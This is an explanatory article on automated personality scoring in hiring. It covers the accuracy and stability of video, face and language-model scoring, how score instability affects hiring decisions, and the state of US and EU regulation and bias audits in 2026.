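Counting words from a fixed dictionary of personality terms is a cruder method and does less well. Cronje (2025) used it to score 161 mock candidates in *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)*. Across all traits, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the judgements of 15 trained raters.

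### Glasses, bookshelves and photographs

The software in Hickman and colleagues' study relied mainly on words. Movements of the face and head made up 28% of the weight in the extraversion models and 9% in the conscientiousness models. Words accounted for at least 80% of the weight in the models for the remaining traits. Commercial products may give more weight to appearance.

In 2021, reporters at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested a product from the Munich company Retorio that scored personality from short videos. Glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background changed the scores. A bookshelf might be weak evidence of openness if the applicant owns and has read the books, but putting on glasses doesn't change a person's personality. Retorio replied that such things also matter in an ordinary job interview.

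That is true of interviewers, and a model trained on observers' ratings will also learn their reactions to headscarves. This defence works only if the score describes the impression an applicant makes. It does not justify an employer in reading the score as a lasting trait, because changing clothes does not change an applicant's personality.

The broadcaster varied things that should not affect a score. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, draws on earlier software research to distinguish such tests from ones that change the evidence itself, which should change the score. A product needs to pass both kinds of test, because it could pass the broadcaster's by ignoring the video altogether.

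Some researchers score personality from the face alone. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel and colleagues scored photographs of business school graduates and related the scores to their careers. Such scores could be very stable because a face changes slowly and a LinkedIn photograph often stays the same for years, but that wouldn't show that personality is stable. A link between the scores and pay or promotion is also ambiguous, because employers react to faces, so a face could affect a career without revealing anything about the person's character.

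### Earlier work with Facebook posts and chatbots

Written language gave better results than video when researchers had enough of it. In 2015, Park and colleagues trained models on the Facebook posts and questionnaires of nearly 70,000 people. Hickman and colleagues put those models' average agreement with self-reports at 0.38, about three times what they achieved from interviews with a few hundred people. The models' scores for different traits overlapped more than the self-reports did, so the models were partly measuring one general quality instead of separate traits. Models also tend to work poorly on text from a different source than they were trained on. In earlier work that Hickman and colleagues describe, models trained on Twitter did not generalize to transcripts of mock interviews.

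A chatbot can interview applicants itself. In 2023, Jinyan Fan and researchers from four other universities published a study of one company's chatbot. Fan's university announced in *Auburn professor's research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one's personality* (2023) that it could infer traits at least as well as questionnaires. *Beyond personality tests*, a summary of the study by the consultancy Master HR, lists more mixed conclusions. The scores were acceptably reliable and agreed well with self-reports, and both results largely held in a different sample. But the scores distinguished poorly between traits and were only weakly related to the outcomes the researchers used as a check, and an employer would be paying for a test that predicts such outcomes. The chatbot's questions may be part of the reason, since they were not designed to bring out personality,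 according to PsyPost's *Understanding ourselves through AI* (2024).

What a chatbot asks makes a large difference. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had people chat with a bot that ran on GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Accuracy was highest when the bot had instructions to draw out information about personality, with an average correlation of 0.44 and a range across traits from 0.25 to 0.64. When language models only read existing Facebook posts, the usual result was around 0.3, according to the studies reviewed in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*

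### One person's posts, two models and two years

The most complete test of stability so far is an Italian study, *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025). It used two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 people, most of them aged 18 to 25. The researchers gave each year's posts separately to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, ten times each, with the same instructions. The participants had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire.

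| Trait | Same posts, repeated runs: Gemini | Same posts, repeated runs: GPT-4o | Same posts, different models | Posts from successive years | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

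The repeated runs describe a single score. The other columns use averages over ten runs, and the last two also average the two models.

Gemini's scores from a single run met the 0.90 minimum reliability for decisions about individuals on every trait, which many questionnaires don't. GPT-4o's did not, but averaging ten runs raised their reliability to at least 0.95 on nearly every trait. An employer can fix this instability cheaply by averaging several runs, but that removes only the randomness in the software, because the model scores the same posts each time.

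Switching models changes scores more, especially for conscientiousness. A vendor that replaced GPT-4o with Gemini would reorder many applicants on that trait even if it averaged ten runs of each. New posts have a larger effect still. Under the statistical model that fitted the German panel, people's true trait levels correlate at about 0.91 after a year, so real change in the participants explains little of the drop to between 0.44 and 0.60. A year of posts seems to contain too little information or depend too much on that year's events. If only real change and unreliability lower the correlations, reliability is about 0.63 for extraversion (0.57 ÷ 0.91) and 0.48 for conscientiousness (0.44 ÷ 0.91).

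Marengo and colleagues interpret the year-to-year correlations as support for the view that traits last and show up in everyday language. The correlations show that something in people's posts lasts, but it could be a hobby or a favourite football club rather than a trait.

The comparison with self-reports supports that doubt. Marengo and colleagues give correlations of 0.18 to 0.31 after correcting for the unreliability of their very short questionnaire, which had two items per trait. By a rough calculation, also correcting for error in the software's scores raises the correlation for extraversion only from 0.27 to about 0.31, so measurement error isn't the main reason for the weak match. Most of what the two models consistently detected in people's posts was different from what those people reported about themselves.

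### Prompts, length and model version

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used language models to score personality from transcripts of interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and compared the results with questionnaire scores for 518 people. Scores from three runs of one small OpenAI model agreed at 0.81 or higher on every trait, and perfectly on conscientiousness. But scores from the three models tested for accuracy correlated with self-reports at no more than 0.25 on any trait, and below 0.15 on most.

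They also varied how much of the transcript the model received. With 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, the correlations for agreeableness and conscientiousness reached 0.22 and 0.21. The full transcript, often several times longer, did no better and produced larger errors on some traits. A very short answer is not enough, but more text beyond a page or two does not guarantee a more accurate score.

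Changing the wording of the instructions had little effect on accuracy. One common variation tells the model to reason step by step about the speaker's language before giving a score. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested this with the newer GPT-5 mini in a follow-up on the same interviews, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.158 with a plain prompt and 0.155 with the reasoning prompt. These figures don't show that an applicant's score would stay the same if the wording changed, because two equally inaccurate prompts can still rank applicants differently.

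Some prompts also ask for a measure of confidence. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* tested adding this request and theoretical descriptions of the traits to the prompt. It found that GPT-4 had difficulty recognizing when a text was unsuitable for judging its author's personality. An applicant whose text reveals little may therefore get a score that looks as reliable as anyone else's.

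A newer model doesn't necessarily do better. GPT-5 mini's best correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4.1 mini in the earlier study, although the prompts differed slightly. Both are small models, and larger ones may produce higher correlations from the same transcripts.

The direction of the errors differed with the material. GPT-4o and Gemini, working from Facebook posts, rated people lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness than they rated themselves. The models that Zhu, Jin and Coifman tested on interviews rated people much higher on both traits, placing up to 300 more of them in the top band than the questionnaire did. The models and participants also differed, and the interviewees had rated themselves unusually low, so the material may not be the only cause. Still, an employer could not assume that the same pass mark for conscientiousness means the same thing for posts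 as for interviews.

### When language models do well

The strongest evidence for language models comes from people who talked freely. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models with no special training for the task either a person's stream of thought or their daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as other people's ratings do, or better, and also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Results differed between models, and the average of all seven agreed best with self-reports.

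In *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan announced that AI can predict personality at least as accurately as the people closest to someone. The comparison measures accuracy against self-reports, so a friend who thinks someone is less organized than they claim is scored as less accurate, even if the friend is right. Diaries and streams of thought also resemble a questionnaire more than a job interview does, because they are full of "I feel" and "I always". Zhu and colleagues suggest this is one reason untrained models did so much worse on their transcripts.

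There is less evidence from hiring itself. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* compares chatbot scores with questionnaire scores for 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro. The two sets of scores agreed on extraversion and conscientiousness but not on the other three traits. The chatbot's scores were less affected by people's wish to look good, which is an advantage when testing applicants. The chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes, though a study this small could easily have missed a weak relationship.

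Training a language model on people's questionnaire scores can help a great deal. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-reports rose with the amount of customization, and that models without any did worst. In the 2026 interview study, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on about 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They did this twice with identical settings:

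| Trait | First training run | Second training run |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.09 | −0.14 |

Retraining the model with the same settings and data more than halved the figure for extraversion, so a vendor that retrains its model should compare the new scores with the old ones, even if it has changed nothing else.

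The 0.72 for conscientiousness is surprisingly high. In the Scottish study, 77-year-olds and a spouse, relative or friend agreed about that trait at only 0.39. There are reasons to doubt that the model could assess strangers from a transcript so much more accurately than friends and family assess people they know.

The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Each study had its own interview questions, so a transcript about fighting fires identifies the speaker as a firefighter. If firefighters described themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could predict conscientiousness well by recognizing the group and giving everyone in it a similar score, but it would not help an employer choose between two firefighters.

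Another result from the paper fits this explanation. A simpler model reached 0.58 for conscientiousness when trained on only 82 people, but 0.48 when trained on all 414. A model should need many more examples to pick up subtle signs of personality than to tell firefighters from students. Zhu and colleagues offer a technical explanation, that they didn't tune this model for each sample size.

The results also seem sensitive to the analysis. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), every correlation was below 0.26, including those from a regression on text-embedding-3-small, the OpenAI tool behind the figure of 0.48. The final test group had only about 104 people, so who was in it could have made a considerable difference.

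Zhu and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply equally to each of the five groups. Training the model on four groups and testing it within the fifth would show how much of the 0.72 remains when both the questions and the people change.

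## What imperfect stability does to a hiring decision

A personality score in hiring is a forecast. An employer who tests an accountant in March for a job starting in May wants to know how conscientious she will be while she works there, which may be for years. The forecast can be useful even if she changes, as long as she remains more conscientious than the runner-up. Choosing between applicants therefore requires rank-order stability from the test until the end of the job. A pass mark also depends on the score itself, but average scores change too slowly for this to matter much over a few years.

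### From a correlation to a decision

Suppose an employer interviews everyone in the top half of the applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r with a second set of scores, the chance that someone above the median the first time is above it again is

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. To see why, plot each applicant as a dot. Its distance to the right is the first score, and its height is the part of the second score that the first doesn't predict, rescaled to the same spread. The two are unrelated, so the cloud of dots is round. People above the first median fill the half of the cloud to the right of a vertical line, and people above the second median fill another half, on one side of a tilted line. The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing that by π, the angle of a half circle, gives the formula. At a correlation of 0.50,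 the arcsine is 0.524, and 0.5 + 0.524 ÷ 3.142 is about 0.67.

| Correlation | Anyone above the median stays above it | Applicant at the 55th percentile | Applicant at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86% | 60% | Over 99% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 56% | 93% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 53% | 77% |
| 0.233 | 57% | 51% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose 100 applicants are scored twice. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.90, the bare minimum for decisions about individuals, about 7 of the 50 applicants in the top half the first time will drop out of it the second time. At 0.233, the correlation between Crystal's dominance scores from resumes and from LinkedIn pages, about 21 will drop out, compared with 25 if the second scores were random.

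The last two columns show that a strong scorer is fairly likely to pass again even at a correlation of 0.75, while an applicant just above the cut-off has little better than an even chance at any correlation in the table. When an employer rejects people just below the cut-off, the outcome is therefore largely a matter of chance.

Most employers test applicants only once. They need to know the applicant's actual level of the trait in later years, which today's score predicts somewhat better than it predicts a later score. With a reliability of 0.80, a score correlates at 0.89 with the trait on the day of the test, so a person who scores above the median has an 85% chance of being above the median on the trait itself. Under the model that fitted the German panel, people's true levels correlate at 0.75 after five years. The score then correlates at 0.67 (0.89 × 0.75) with the trait five years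 later, and the chance falls to 73%. Measurement error on the day of the test therefore lowers the chance by 15 percentage points, slightly more than the 12 points lost to five years of real change.

### Predicting performance, now and later

A personality trait is only a rough guide to how well someone will do a job. Sackett and colleagues estimate that conscientiousness correlates with job performance at 0.25 when the test questions are about work. At that correlation, someone who scores in the top half on the test has a 58% chance of being in the top half on performance. Structured interviews correlate with performance at 0.42, which makes the equivalent chance 64%.

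Instability lowers these figures surprisingly little. If performance in any year depends on the person's level of the trait in that year, the correlation of 0.25 shrinks in proportion to the trait's stability, to 0.23 after one year, 0.19 after five and 0.18 after ten. The 58% chance falls only to 56% over the decade. This rough calculation suggests that a good questionnaire's main weakness in hiring is the trait's weak relationship to performance, not how fast the trait changes.

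The meta-analyses can't confirm the decline directly, since most of their studies tested people who already had the job. *Personality scale validities increase throughout medical school* (Lievens, Ones and Dilchert, 2009) followed one European country's entire 1997 intake of medical students and found the opposite. The corrected correlation between conscientiousness and grades rose from 0.18 in the first year to 0.45 in the seventh. Extraversion and openness also became better predictors. The researchers attribute this to the larger share of applied practice in the later years, because these traits matter more in practice than in lectures.

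These results show that the work can change more than the person does. They don't prove that scores predict performance better as time passes, because grades aren't job performance and the number of students fell from 627 to 306. An employer who checks a test against new recruits' performance in their first three months may learn little about how well it predicts their third year.

### Jobs that change the people in them

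A job may also change the trait the employer tested. In *Work experiences and personality development in young adulthood*, Roberts, Caspi and Moffitt (2003) followed about 900 New Zealanders from age 18 to 26. Traits at 18 predicted the kind of work people had at 26, and their experiences at work were linked to changes in their traits. Work tended to strengthen the traits that had led people into it. For example, an assertive 18-year-old might find a job with some authority and become more assertive in it. The study wasn't an experiment, and some people may have found those jobs because they were already changing.

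If jobs strengthen the differences that people bring to them, they make the employer's forecast more accurate. Even if a job changes everyone who holds it, this does little harm to the forecast, because the employer is comparing candidates for the same job. A job that makes the person hired more orderly would probably have done the same for the runner-up.

The forecast fails if the job changes some people more than others, for instance by making disorganized recruits as organized as the rest. The employer would then reject applicants for low scores that the job would have raised. It would be unlikely to find out, because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have developed in the job.

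### Comparing old scores with new ones

Many employers keep applicants on file, and sooner or later someone compares a stored score with a fresh one. The best estimate of a person's present level allows for both error and the time that has passed:

estimated level now = average + reliability × stability since the test × (score − average)

The four-item conscientiousness scale has an average of 14 and a reliability of 0.80. Suppose one applicant scored 17 five years ago and another scores 16 today. With a five-year stability of 0.75, the first applicant's estimated level is 14 + 0.80 × 0.75 × 3 = 15.8, and the second's is 14 + 0.80 × 2 = 15.6. The first applicant is still ahead, but by far less than the error in either estimate. If the first applicant's score were only one year old, the estimate would be 16.2. Questionnaire scores therefore keep much of their value for several years, at least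 for adults whose rank relative to other people has settled. A score from the age of 19 should count for less.

Software adds a problem that a paper questionnaire doesn't have, because the vendor may have changed the model since the first applicant was scored, as Humantic AI did when it corrected its steadiness scores. Hickman and colleagues found that two models can rank the same people very differently. An employer can remove the effect of an update by keeping the original documents and scoring both applicants again with the same version, but the first applicant's documents are still five years old.

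Age complicates the comparison even when both scores are new. Suppose 22-year-olds average 13 for conscientiousness and 35-year-olds average 14.5. A 22-year-old woman who scores 15 is 2 points above the average for her age, while a 35-year-old man who scores 16 is 1.5 points above the average for his. But he is the more conscientious of the two now, which is what matters for a job that starts next month. Comparing each of them with people of the same age would better indicate whether she will be more conscientious at 35 than he is today, but few employers need to know that.

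The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish jointly, calls for a clear policy on how long an organization keeps identifiable scores and how it uses them over time. According to its commentary, scores can become obsolete, and organizations should generally not use outdated ones. It gives no number of years, so each organization has to set its own limit. A single limit is unlikely to suit both scores from a questionnaire and scores from a LinkedIn page, which its owner can edit at any time.

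### Second attempts

An applicant who fails a test may pass on a second try without having changed. Suppose the pass mark is half a standard deviation below average and an applicant scores a full standard deviation below. With a reliability of 0.80, the expected second score is 0.8 standard deviations below average, because part of the first result was probably bad luck. The applicant then has roughly a 31% chance of passing the second time. The chance is higher if the applicant has worked out which answers the employer wants.

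Counting only the latest or the highest score rewards applicants for retaking the test. Averaging the two scores is better, since by the Spearman-Brown formula two tests that each have a reliability of 0.80 have a combined reliability of 0.89. Any coaching the applicant had between the tests still affects the average.

The US government's main guidelines on hiring tests advise employers to give applicants "a reasonable opportunity" for retesting (*Retesting of applicants*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2000 edition). It is unclear how this applies to software that reads documents. Resubmitting an unchanged plain-text resume to Crystal a month later would not have changed the result. Because Humantic AI stored profiles, even an applicant who had rewritten their resume entirely might have received the old result.

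### American law in December 2026

No general federal rule in the United States requires a private employer's personality test to be reliable or valid, but both qualities can matter in a discrimination case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an applicant can challenge a test that produces unequal results by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even if the employer did not intend them. This is called a disparate impact claim. If the applicant shows that the test causes the disparity, the employer has to prove that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

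The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* have for decades been employers' reference for how to prove that a test is job-related. The Guidelines don't accept promotional literature as evidence, so a vendor's advertised accuracy of 85% wouldn't count. Nor can an employer defend a personality test solely on the grounds that its content resembles the job. The employer needs evidence that scores are related to job performance, or that the test measures a trait that successful work requires. The Guidelines set no minimum for retest correlations. They provide for reviewing whether validity studies are still current, but they set no fixed expiry date for the studies, and the review doesn't address the age of an applicant's score.

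The Guidelines are now close to repeal. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked for the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM kept the requirement that federal hiring practices be job-related and professionally developed.

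For private employers, the EEOC planned a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines from January 2027, though the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes such dates as aspirational. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review by October, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation records, but must still go through public comment.

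Repealing the Guidelines would remove the method of proof, but employers could still be liable. Ogletree Deakins notes that the statute itself provides both the applicant's claim and the employer's defence, and that courts may still treat the Guidelines' principles as persuasive. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department's opinion also "does not have the force and effect of law".

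The opinion could still make weak tests easier to defend. According to another Ogletree Deakins analysis, the opinion calls selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks "presumptively job-related". The examples don't include personality tests. If courts extended the presumption to them, a rejected applicant might have to prove that a score has nothing to do with the job, which an outsider can seldom do without the vendor's data.

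### The European Union's delayed rules

European law comes closer to regulating consistency itself. The EU's AI Act treats software for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk. It exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but not those that profile people, as personality scoring does. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, make sure their systems perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", and declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions.

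None of this binds hiring software yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the obligations were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act's transitional rule exempts systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a vendor could keep selling an old product without meeting the obligations.

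Article 15 also leaves room for unstable scores. It requires the system's accuracy to be consistent, but not each person's score. Two versions of a model could each correlate with questionnaires at 0.25 and still rank applicants very differently. The article sets no minimum correlation, and it leaves methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. An auditor would have a good argument for testing, as part of robustness, whether file formats or updates change people's scores, but the article doesn't explicitly mention such a test.

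### Bias audits and noisy scores

Some American states and cities are adding rules while the federal government withdraws. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. The auditor doesn't have to score anyone twice or compare the scores with job performance.

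A tool that gave everyone a random number would do very well in such an audit, since about half of every group would score above the median. Partly random scores also improve the result, but by less. Suppose two equally large groups differ by half a standard deviation on what a tool measures. With perfect reliability, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.67. With a reliability of 0.25, noise would reduce the gap in scores to a quarter of a standard deviation. The shares would then be 55% and 45%, a ratio of 0.82.

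New York sets no minimum ratio, but the federal Guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Only the reliable version of this tool would fall below four-fifths, so a vendor could improve its audit results by making the scores less reliable.
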